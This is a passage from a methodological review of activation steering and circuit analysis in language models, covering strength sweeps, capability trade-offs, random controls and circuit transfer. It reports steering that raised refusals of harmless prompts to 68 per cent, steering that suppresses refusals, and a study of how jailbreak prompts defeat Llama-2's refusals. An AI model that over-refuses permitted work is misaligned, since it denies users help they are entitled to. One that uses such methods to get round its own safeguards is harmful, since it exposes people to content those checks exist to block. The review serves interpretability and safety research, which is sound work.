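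The maximum effects that Pinto estimated from the curves differed by at most 0.013 between chat and agents. Pinto draws no conclusion about efficacy from this match because some of the sweeps were designed to reduce refusals, and their curves end near zero refusals in both settings, however many refusals there were to begin with. The term "coherent efficacy" in Pinto refers instead to whether the output is still coherent at a given strength.

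A collapse can also distort an estimate of potency. In a sweep on OLMo-2-7B, another open model, the effect in the agent reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, after the text had broken down. The fitted curve mainly followed this fall and put the half-effect point at 37. By that estimate, the agent needed 20 units more strength than chat, but the points where the measured curves first crossed the halfway level suggested it needed 3.6 units less. Pinto excluded the sweep, although it would have given the largest positive shift in the study.

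### Different behaviours have different curves

The curve also depends on the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The scores generally rose at low strengths, peaked, and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. For a few behaviours, mostly formatting ones, the scores kept rising with strength.

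The fall in the scores is consistent with the theory that a concept's probability keeps rising, because the theory is about the next token and the judge scored whole answers. A model that repeats "joy" fifty times has made the word very probable, but a judge may not count the result as a joyful answer.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with simply asking the same model for the behaviour in the prompt:

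| Kind of behaviour | Average score with steering | Average score with prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable tendencies, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These results suggest that steering can change a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The prompting scores show that the model has this knowledge, so the low steering scores reflect a limit of the method or the chosen direction.

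The ranking of behaviours is less secure. Bas and Novak write that stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits in the strength sweeps, but their table shows the reverse order. All the results also come from one layer of one model, and another layer might have worked better for the public figures.

The difference between the model's activations on positive and negative examples of a behaviour did not predict the scores. The correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.05. For one of the stock characters, a vegan, building the direction from more examples let the model tolerate stronger steering.

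### Features that never reach the threshold

Researchers who compare many directions often reduce each curve to the lowest strength that produces a chosen effect, but some directions don't produce it at any strength tested. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with SAE features at strengths up to 20 and recorded the lowest strength at which each feature raised the share of prompts that the model refused by 10 percentage points. They treat a feature that doesn't reach this threshold as right-censored, a term from survival analysis, which here means that the feature's threshold is above 20, if it has one.

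The share of censored features was zero among 300 features in Llama 3.1 8B, 3 per cent at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B and 46 per cent at layer 36. Leaving these features out would make the two Gemma layers look similar, because the features that did reach the threshold needed an average strength of 4.25 at layer 20 and 4.83 at layer 36. Counting the censored features as having no effect would also be wrong, since Khan and colleagues report that steering with them at −20 greatly reduced refusals. These features still might not reach the threshold at a positive strength above 20, because the text might collapse first.

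Censoring also depends on the threshold and the measure. In one set of features, 3 per cent were censored at a threshold of 5 percentage points and 30 per cent at a threshold of 20. In a check against an independent judge, the automatic classifier detected only 57.5 per cent of refusals, and most of those it missed were less explicit. Some features may therefore have been recorded as censored even though they passed the threshold.

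Even when the threshold is clear, the average curve may hide how individual answers change. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets the strength for each SAE feature so that answers score 30 out of 100 on average. Most answers are either on topic or completely derailed, so an average of 30 usually reflects a mixture of the two. A smooth strength curve may likewise come from individual answers switching abruptly at different strengths.

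### What a flat strength curve leaves open

How much a flat strength curve rules out depends first on where the sweep ended. If the text was still readable at the highest strength tested, the behaviour may be triggered only at a higher one. The response below the triggering strength is a poor predictor of the response above it. In weak steering tests, Liu found that four neurons known to control a behaviour had hardly more effect than random neurons from the same layers, and one random neuron had more effect than three of the four.

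A flat curve is much stronger evidence if the sweep continues until the text collapses. It then suggests that no strength of this direction can control the behaviour on these prompts without breaking the model. The steps must be small enough not to miss a working strength, since a sweep that went from *g* = 0.1 straight to *g* = 2 would skip the language neuron's whole control window. The researcher also has to check that the intervention moved the residual stream, because raising a neuron's activation in Gemma hardly moves it.

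The output must also be long enough for the effect to appear. Liu's arithmetic neuron had no visible effect in the first six generated tokens at any strength, and the product appeared only at the eighth. A sweep that measured only the next token would have been flat. The language neuron acts on the first token at most strengths in its window, but near the trigger strength the language switch can take 96 tokens to appear.

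Even a thorough sweep tests only one direction at one layer. Two of the 15 neurons Liu tested had no effect on the behaviour at any strength that kept the output readable. Both were near the end of their models, where few layers remain to act on the change. The same direction might have worked at an earlier layer, and another direction might have worked at the same layer, as with the German features in the backdoor experiment.

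A model may be able to perform a behaviour even if steering each of many neurons separately gives a flat curve. Liu tested 1,200 neurons in Llama for one that would turn ordinary answers into JSON, a structured data format, and found none. But the model produced valid JSON on all six prompts that asked for it. Several neurons may have to change together, and only a sweep over the number of components changed at once could reveal this.

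An average over prompts can combine flat and steep curves. In the language experiment in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, some activations switched to a non-English token, but others didn't at any strength. Most of those that didn't switch came from the middle of a word, where the model had to finish the word.

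## How is the intended effect weighed against damage to the model?

A steered model can lose much of its general ability while its text still reads well. A strength sweep that stops only when the text becomes incoherent may therefore include many settings that damage the model too much to be useful. Plotting the intended effect against side effects helps to separate those settings from the useful ones.

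Most studies measure side effects as lost capability (lower accuracy on benchmarks unrelated to the target behaviour) or lost coherence. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) defines coherence as the text's grammatical correctness, consistency and relevance to the prompt.

### Five settings and the gaps between them

Suppose a researcher tests five strengths and gets these invented results:

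| α | Answers showing the behaviour | Benchmark accuracy | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 68% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 67% | 1 |
| 4 | 62% | 65% | 3 |
| 6 | 70% | 58% | 10 |
| 8 | 41% | 35% | 33 |

The strongest setting is dominated, because α = 4 and α = 6 both have a larger effect and lose less accuracy. The other four settings form the frontier. Raising α from 2 to 4 increases the behaviour by 32 points and lowers accuracy by 2, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases the behaviour by only 8 points and lowers accuracy by 7.

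Plots usually join the frontier points with straight lines, but a setting between two tested strengths may not fall on the line. The midpoint between α = 4 and α = 6 is an effect of 66 per cent and a loss of 6.5 points, but if the damage begins just above 4, α = 5 might give 64 per cent and a loss of 9. Choosing randomly between the two strengths for each prompt would give the midpoint on average, though every answer would still come from one setting or the other. Without further tests, α = 4 is the best known single setting for anyone willing to lose at most 6 points.

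Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, found that drawing a line between measured points can suggest an effect that never occurred. They steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning and looked for the strength that produced half of the largest change in length. When every answer at a strength failed to end properly, they recorded the length as zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering towards longer answers raised the median from 203 tokens to 258 at a strength of 40, but at higher strengths the answers began to fail. The drop to zero then counted as the largest change, so the halfway point was about 100 tokens, even though the steering was meant to lengthen answers. The line from the last working strength to the first failing one passes through 100, but no measured answers of that length support that point.

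In all 60 runs, the half-effect point fell in a gap like this, next to a collapse. The estimated accuracy loss averaged 8 points where fewer than 5 per cent of answers failed at the neighbouring strengths, and 53 points where at least 30 per cent failed. Bhandari and Wade therefore excluded strengths at which more than 10 per cent of answers failed before choosing the target effect.

### A budget for lost capability

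Another way to choose a setting is to set a limit on lost capability and take the largest effect within it. Deepanshu Raj does this in *How Far Can You Steer?* for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. The study steers each behaviour up and down in each model, which gives 56 cases. It uses contrastive activation addition (CAA), which builds directions as differences of averages. Each test has two possible answers, and the effect is the change in the probability of the one that shows the behaviour.

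Raj first chooses the layer, by its effect on behaviour alone. Raj scans every layer at α = −1 and α = 1 to find the most responsive region, then tests nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each of nine layers there and keeps the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions.

Only then does capability matter. At the chosen layer, Raj measures the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). For each benchmark *k*, *L*ₖ(α) is the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on that change. A strength is allowed under a budget ε if

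min *L*ₖ(α) ≥ −ε,

so even the pessimistic estimate for the worst benchmark has to stay within the budget. Raj picks the allowed strength with the largest effect, which may be zero, and then tests it on new data without further adjustment. To pass, a setting must show a reliable gain in behaviour and stay within the same budget again.

| Budget | Non-zero strengths chosen | Passed on new data | Share of those chosen | Share of all 56 cases |
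|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Pooled over the three budgets, the behavioural gains averaged 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and 12.4 on new data. Under the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 chosen settings kept a reliable gain, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

Part of that failure may be due to how strict the test is. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on a fraction *f* of *n* questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Average accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end of an ordinary 95 per cent interval is about 1.96√(*f*/*n*) below zero. With 1,500 questions, that distance exceeds 1 point once *f* reaches 4 per cent, and 3 points once *f* reaches about 35 per cent. Raj also warns that the low pass rate at 1 point may reflect conservative confidence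 bounds as well as real damage.

Choosing the layer by its effect, before weighing damage, rules out a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage. These frontiers therefore show the best strength at one layer, which may not be the best that CAA can do.

### Equal strength or equal effect

To compare the side effects of steering in two models, a researcher can use the same strength in both or adjust the strengths until the effects match. The results can point in opposite directions, as these invented numbers for a model and a compressed copy show:

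| α | Original: effect | Original: accuracy lost | Compressed: effect | Compressed: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 6 | 60 | 4 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 70 | 7 | 60 | 6 |

The compressed model loses less accuracy than the original at every steering strength α, but at an effect of 60 it loses 6 points and the original loses 4. Steering is less potent in the compressed model, so it needs a higher α for the same effect. Comparing the models at equal strength is relevant for someone who will compress the model and leave α alone, while comparing them at equal effect is relevant for someone who will adjust α afterwards.

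Bhandari and Wade compared models at equal effect to study quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. They steered three models towards positive or negative sentiment in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The 16-bit version set the target, usually half of its largest effect. They found the strength α* at which each version reached the target and computed

cost = accuracy(0) − accuracy(α*)

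on GSM8K, the school maths problems. The 8-bit versions lost 1.0 point less than the 16-bit ones, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.6 less to 0.7 more. This lies within the 3-point margin that they had set in advance for treating the costs as equivalent, though three models are too few for a general conclusion. For the 4-bit versions, the interval ran from 6.7 points less to 3.3 more, which settles little.

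Subtracting each version's own starting accuracy hides any damage that compression did beforehand. Without steering, Mistral-7B scored 54.5 per cent on GSM8K at 16 bits and 36.5 at 4 bits. Yet the drop from steering was 8 points smaller for the 4-bit version than for the 16-bit one. Bhandari and Wade attribute this partly to the 4-bit model having less accuracy to lose. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 16-bit models lost only 2 to 5 points. A difference of 8 implies that steering slightly improved the 4-bit model, unless the estimate is too high, which is possible given its interval of 2.4 to 13.5. Reporting the final accuracy next to the drop would keep readers from mistaking the 4-bit Mistral for the better choice.

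### From refusal features to conditional steering

Concern about these trade-offs grew partly from attempts to make models safer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for SAE features that make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. They fixed the activation of the most effective feature at 10 or 12 and compared the results with those from a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling the model to consider safety. The refusal rates below are for WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts.

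| | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Raising the intervention setting from 10 to 12 increased refusals on unsafe prompts by 5 points, but lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

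O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the drop in accuracy. The model had become much more likely to choose option C on MMLU. When they instead amplified a feature that makes the model talk about philosophy, accuracy sometimes fell even further. This suggests that the damage came from the way they steered, not from a conflict between safety and ability.

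They proposed steering only when a prompt requires it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, apply this idea to individual tokens. At each layer, they train a classifier on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. Its output *h*, between 0 and 1, estimates how much a token's activation *t* resembles those from the toxic sentences. The new activation is

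(1 − *h*)*t* + *h* *T*(*t*),

where *T*(*t*) is the activation after ordinary steering. A neutral token with *h* near 0 stays almost unchanged, and a toxic one with *h* near 1 gets the full intervention.

They compared methods under the same limits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, could rise by at most 5 per cent on Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3 per cent. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output at the best setting within those limits.

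| | No steering | CAA | CAA with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

Conditional steering doesn't guarantee a better trade-off. CAST, an earlier method that switches steering on or off, left toxicity at 14.1 per cent in Gemma, far worse than plain CAA.

The side-effect measures also favour conditional methods. Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are mostly neutral, so the classifier should trigger little steering on them. Good scores there show that the method avoids unnecessary steering, but they are little evidence of the quality of the text when it does steer. In a demonstration, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given a story about a monkey that loves bananas, one conditional version avoided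 bananas but continued with a useless, garbled fragment about a text file.

### Forecasting side effects

Conditional steering determines when to intervene. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tries to predict which SAE features are worth steering with, using properties that can be measured without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction aligns with those of other features, which features are active at the same time, and how strongly its direction affects the logits.

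To fit and test the predictions, Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models at α = 1 and measured stability and collateral. Stability is high if a feature changes the logits in the same direction in different contexts. Collateral is the number of later SAE features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the change in the logits. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of disturbed features ranged from 0.38 in Gemma-2 2B to 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B.

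Duan then compared features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy, using features and texts that had not been used to fit the predictions. In GPT-2 Small, the clean group had lower collateral and higher stability. In Llama, the clean group's collateral was about a quarter lower (0.209 compared with 0.281), but its stability was not reliably higher. In Pythia-70M, the clean group was reliably better only in stability, and in Gemma only in collateral, by a very small amount. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so a researcher who moves to a new model would probably have to refit the predictions by steering with a few hundred features.

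Dividing by the change in the logits can make a harmful feature score better, because that change includes unwanted effects. If two features each disturb ten later features but one changes the logits twice as much, that one gets half the collateral score, even if all the extra change is harmful. Duan also doesn't measure benchmark accuracy, so the forecasts can help narrow down a list of features but can't show where a feature would fall on a plot of effect against lost capability.

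### Errors in scoring and comparison

An intervention that makes a model's text incoherent can look successful, because a toxicity classifier, for example, will probably give meaningless text a low score. Many studies use a coherence filter, which admits only settings whose text passes a quality threshold, but the choice of threshold can change how methods compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) requires scores above 85 out of 100 for both fluency and following the prompt. On a test of steering towards emotions, raising that threshold from 75 to 90 lowered the reported percentage increase by 94 points for CAA and 64 points for the paper's own method, but did not change it for a third method, SEA. Reporting results at several thresholds would show whether the ranking of methods depends on the threshold.

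Another safeguard is to compare the intervention with a control that does equal damage. Raj scaled random directions until they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA direction did, measured by KL divergence. The random directions hardly changed the target behaviour, so general disruption doesn't explain the gains from CAA.

Dropping collapsed outputs causes a different error. Suppose method A's outputs collapse on 40 of 100 prompts, and 45 of the other 60 show the behaviour. Method B's outputs never collapse, and 60 of the 100 show the behaviour. With collapsed outputs dropped, A's success rate is 75 per cent against B's 60, but over all prompts A's rate is only 45 per cent.

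Raj ran into this when testing free-form answers at strengths chosen under the 3-point budget. Steering Llama 3.1 away from refusal produced answers that didn't end within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts, and steering it towards hallucination did so on 5. Raj also removed those prompts from the unsteered and oppositely steered results, which keeps the comparison fair for the remaining prompts. But the averages leave out the prompts on which steering failed most badly. Raj, like Bhandari and Wade, keeps this information by reporting the failure rate separately.

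Some benchmarks don't show the damage when only the last token is steered. Bhandari and Wade first steered this way on MMLU and found the same accuracy at every strength. The model answers an MMLU question in one step, so it received the added vector only once. When they steered every token of the question, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent. They switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning and receives the vector again with each new token.

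The three benchmarks in *How Far Can You Steer?* may have a similar weakness, since none requires the model to write an answer. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point budget, GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual falls were statistically clear, because each test had 64 questions. Still, the average shows that limiting the loss to 3 points on some benchmarks doesn't limit it to 3 points on others.

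Scoring errors can also make an intervention look more damaging than it is. Bhandari and Wade found that their program had missed some correct GSM8K answers. Fixing this changed 1,644 marks and restored a Llama run that they had excluded because the damage seemed too great.

Finally, methods can receive unequal amounts of tuning. Bhalla and colleagues point out that α has to be tuned separately for each method. Testing a method at nine strengths in each of 30 layers gives 270 settings to choose from, while testing it at a single layer gives nine. Widely spaced strengths can also miss a good setting. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) tests activation steering at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, steering broke nearly every answer for three of the six behaviours, but a multiplier between 0 and 0.5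 might have worked.

The comparison should also include prompting as a baseline, because a frontier of steering methods alone can't show whether steering is worthwhile. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares several steering methods with a prompt that asks for the behaviour, and none gives a better trade-off between effect and damage than the prompt in either of the two models tested.

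## How much of a curve is noise, selection or an unrepresentative test set?

Even if each of a model's 1,000 components has zero average effect across all possible prompts for a task, some will seem to help and others to hurt on a particular sample of prompts. If the errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the ten highest estimates will average about 2.7 standard errors above zero. On a fresh sample of prompts, the estimates for the same ten components will average about zero.

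### Why ranking and evaluation need separate prompts

This selection effect can produce an entire curve. Let the standard error be 0.01 logits, and let the components' effects add up. A researcher ranks the components from highest to lowest estimate and runs a removal sweep:

| Components removed (K) | Fall in logit difference, ranking prompts | Average fall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0 |
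| 100 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 0 |

On the ranking prompts, the curve rises steeply, levels off near K = 500 and then falls. A reader could see a knee, a plateau and a set of components that oppose the behaviour. Rerunning the sweep on the same prompts would give the same curve, because the components do have these effects on those prompts.

When components have real effects, selection exaggerates them. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero, with a spread equal to the standard error, a component's estimated effect will shrink by half on average when measured on new prompts. With four times as many ranking prompts, the standard error halves and the estimate shrinks by only a fifth.

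Choosing a layer, a steering strength or a value of K is also selection, so it needs its own data. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models away from sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated opinion whether or not it is right. They chose among eight strengths using half of the questions and reported results on the other half. Because they repeated this with several random splits, 12 to 15 per cent of the test questions in each split had also been used to choose a strength in another. They disclose the overlap but haven't measured its effect.

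Researchers also select when they choose which results to report. Kelkar and colleagues steered models with directions for roles such as Skeptic, taken from an existing library. In Gemma 2 27B, the three sceptical roles in their main analysis had on average 68 per cent of the effect of a direction built specifically for sycophancy with CAA, the difference-of-averages method. They left out two other sceptical roles, listed in an appendix, partly because those roles needed the opposite sign in the other model they tested. Including them would lower the average to 59 per cent.

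### What a null result can exclude

If an intervention changes the answer on a share *p* of all prompts of some kind, the chance of seeing no change in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If an intervention changes none of 40 prompts, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 7 per cent, using a one-sided 95 per cent bound. With no changes in 4 prompts, it could be as high as about 53 per cent. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 prompts with no changes. The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent, and forty sentences built from one template may provide little more information than one sentence.

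Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, drew a broad conclusion from four prompts. They tested 30 prompts designed to make Llama-2-7B-chat answer requests it normally refuses, and four worked. For each of the four, they ablated the three features whose activation had risen most compared with a harmless prompt, and the model still didn't go back to refusing. They inferred that the prompts work through many features, with enough redundancy to survive the ablation.

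An ablation that restored refusals on half of all such prompts would still have a 6 per cent chance of failing on all four. Wagle and colleagues give further reasons for caution:

- The three features accounted for only about 15 per cent of the activation of all the features that had newly appeared.
- They chose the features by activation, not by their effect on the output.
- The features came from early layers, although another of their analyses suggests that relevant computation continues later.
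- Four successful prompts give little statistical power.

The 15 per cent figure can't hold for every prompt. For one of the four, the paper lists only three newly active features, so the ablation should have removed them all. Ablating too few features is therefore an unlikely explanation for that prompt, but the important features could still have been in later layers. The paper also mentions that related features became more active after ablation, which would support the redundancy account, but it doesn't show the data.

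A positive result in the same study raises the selection problem. Of four measures of how the prompts altered the model's computation, one correlated with success (*r* = 0.46). In a subset of 11 prompts, a threshold of 0.8 on this measure separated all four successes from all seven failures. But the threshold came from those same 11 prompts, and one of the successes had originally been in a different category. A run on 500 new pairs of prompts couldn't test the threshold, because the two prompts in each pair were about unrelated topics, so there was nothing to compare and the measure was always zero.

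Bayat Makou and colleagues report a much more informative null result from testing whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. They found 75 circuits in five Pythia models, using five sets of words and three repetitions for each model and set. Circuits from different word sets had different edges, but the edges specific to one set also helped on the others. The comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so large advantages are unlikely.

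They also checked that their method could find a difference where one existed. They trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit method then detected the difference in all six.

### A band of random interventions

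An effect too large to be sampling noise can still have little to do with the chosen direction, because a model may respond the same way to any disturbance. Kelkar and colleagues therefore steered with ten random directions at every strength in their sweep. They plotted the mean of the ten, plus and minus one standard deviation, as a band behind the other curves.

Their sycophancy score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus the log-probability of the other answer. The table shows how the score changed at the strength they chose for the three sceptical roles.

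| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without steering | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Change with random directions (mean ± standard deviation) | −0.15 ± 0.15 | −0.76 ± 0.91 |
| Change with the three roles | −0.52 to −0.71 | −1.70 to −2.27 |
| Distance from the random mean, in standard deviations | 2.5 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.7 |

In Gemma, the curve for the roles leaves the band for random directions at half the chosen strength, which is good evidence that the direction matters. In Qwen, the roles' effects are larger but not unusual for a random direction. The CAA direction's effect in Qwen is also only about one standard deviation beyond the mean for random directions at the same strength. Every role passed a significance test in both models on all three test splits, but the test compared steered answers with unsteered ones, so a random direction might have passed too. Kelkar and colleagues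 acknowledge that part of the effect in Qwen may come from a general sensitivity to disturbance.

Ten random directions are also rather few. If the tested direction were no different from a random one, it would still have the largest effect one time in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes 19 random directions.

A random direction is a fair control only if it matches the tested intervention in other respects, most obviously strength. In a side experiment by Kelkar and colleagues, Qwen answered all 16 factual questions correctly when steered towards Skeptic or Judge, but produced repetitive nonsense every time when steered in a random direction. As they point out, they had run the random direction at ten times the roles' strength, so the contrast doesn't show that the roles are safer. The layer should match too, because the same vector can have a much larger effect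 at one layer than at another.

In removal sweeps, the random sets also need the same kinds of component as the circuit, because removing a whole MLP block usually has a larger effect than removing one attention head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) drew its random sets from outside each circuit and matched them to it in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. That can be difficult when a circuit contains most of the model's components of one kind. Gemma-2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and over 90 per cent of the components in its EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. A circuit of 20 components would contain about 19 MLP blocks, leaving only about seven for a random set that needs the same number.

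For SAE features, the control should match in activity as well. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so ablating a random one usually does nothing, and almost any active feature looks special by comparison. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compared each tested feature with the ten others from the same layer that were closest in average activation and in the length of the vector each feature writes. Its SAEs fix that length at 1 for every feature, so in practice it matched on average activation alone. Features with the same average can still be active in different patterns, since a feature that reaches 10 on 1 per cent of inputs and is inactive on the rest has the same average as one that stays at 0.1 on all of them.

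### Early tests against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into formal tests. They examined six known circuits, two from transformers built to run a given program and four from trained models. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits of a given size. The circuits for indirect objects and for year completion in GPT-2 Small passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's edges.

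The results differed on three stricter tests: whether the circuit does better than the full model about as often as it does worse, whether the model's performance without the circuit is independent of the full model's performance, and whether every edge is needed. The two built-in circuits passed all three. Of the others, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed two and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The indirect object and year circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the indirect object circuit and about 50 per cent from the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

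A circuit passes the first two strict tests if they detect no difference but, as with any null result, that doesn't show there is none. A small set of prompts makes passing easier, and Shi and colleagues note that they didn't measure how often the tests miss a real difference. The first test also ignores the size of the errors, so a circuit whose output is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest could pass.

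### Is it the same circuit on every example, and only on this task?

A removal curve averaged over prompts suggests that the model uses the same components for all of them. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the components separately on each of 1,000 examples and took the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits, then ablated the task's circuit on 200 other examples.

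They did this for whole heads and MLP blocks, and again for individual MLP neurons. These are the results with EAP-IG:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits of all six tasks, 14 of them MLP blocks. In a sweep that removes such components, the score could fall steeply and stay well below the random band, even though the model needs the same blocks for arithmetic and for science questions. Plotting other tasks' scores under the same ablations would show this.

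The neurons were specific to the task, except that ablating the indirect object neurons didn't change accuracy on indirect objects. The sets were also inconsistent across examples, which their size may partly explain. Ten per cent of the neurons is at least 22,900, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for verb agreement in a larger model. Most of the neurons in so large a set probably have tiny effects, and noise could easily determine which of them were selected. Li and Subramani also tried smaller sets, but even their smallest, 1 per cent, contained over 2,000 neurons.

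If different prompts depend on different neurons, ranking neurons by average score will favour one that matters slightly on every prompt over one that is crucial on a few. The averaged curve may then rise slowly even though each answer depends on a small set of neurons.

### Does a circuit work on another version of the task?

A circuit can be faithful on average and still combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two tasks. One was addition, and the other was recalling which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, they kept 5 per cent of the edges and measured faithfulness on each task:

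| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit performs at least as well as the single-task circuits. Nearly all of its edges appear in at least one of them. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's score could mistake it for a single mechanism.

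They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in the indirect object sentences, and found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. They tested each circuit on 200 prompts per variant and compared it with the circuit found for that variant. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction only for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

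Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from the objects-in-boxes task, so the sample is unbalanced. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed whenever the shortfall exceeded their estimate of sampling noise, so some failures may be small.

These results are compatible with the broad transfer that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, because they changed only how common the words were, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure, difficulty or subject of the prompts. In both studies, running a circuit on the other prompts was more informative than comparing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues got different edges even when they repeated the search on the same kind of words. In the 136 pairs, the typical overlap between two circuits' edges (1 means identical) was 0.54 where transfer worked both ways and 0.45 where it failed both ways.

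### What to plot instead of one average

Averages can make very different results look the same. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 prompts that all start with a logit difference of 4. In the first model, ablating the top ten components lowers the logit difference to 1.5 on every prompt. In the second, it lowers the logit difference to −1 on 50 prompts, while the other 50 stay at 4 however many more components the researcher removes. The average is 1.5 in both models, even though half the answers flip in the second and none flip in the first.

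Plotting the share of flipped answers separates these two cases, but it can also mislead. In the second model, that curve rises early to 50 per cent and stays there because the ten components fully control the answer on half of the prompts and have no control on the rest. A reader could mistake this for partial control on every prompt. If instead each of the 100 prompts flipped at a different K, the average would be a straight line, which would look like control spread across many components even though each answer depended on a single component at the moment it flipped.

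A heat map with a row for each prompt, a column for each value of K and colour for the logit difference avoids much of this. Sorting the rows by the K at which the answer first flips puts prompts that flip early and prompts that never flip in separate blocks. The prompts that never flip have to stay in the plot, since a median over the others would hide them. Marking each row with its template or subject can show what the prompts in a block have in common. The map also shows answers that flip back, which a list of first flips would miss.

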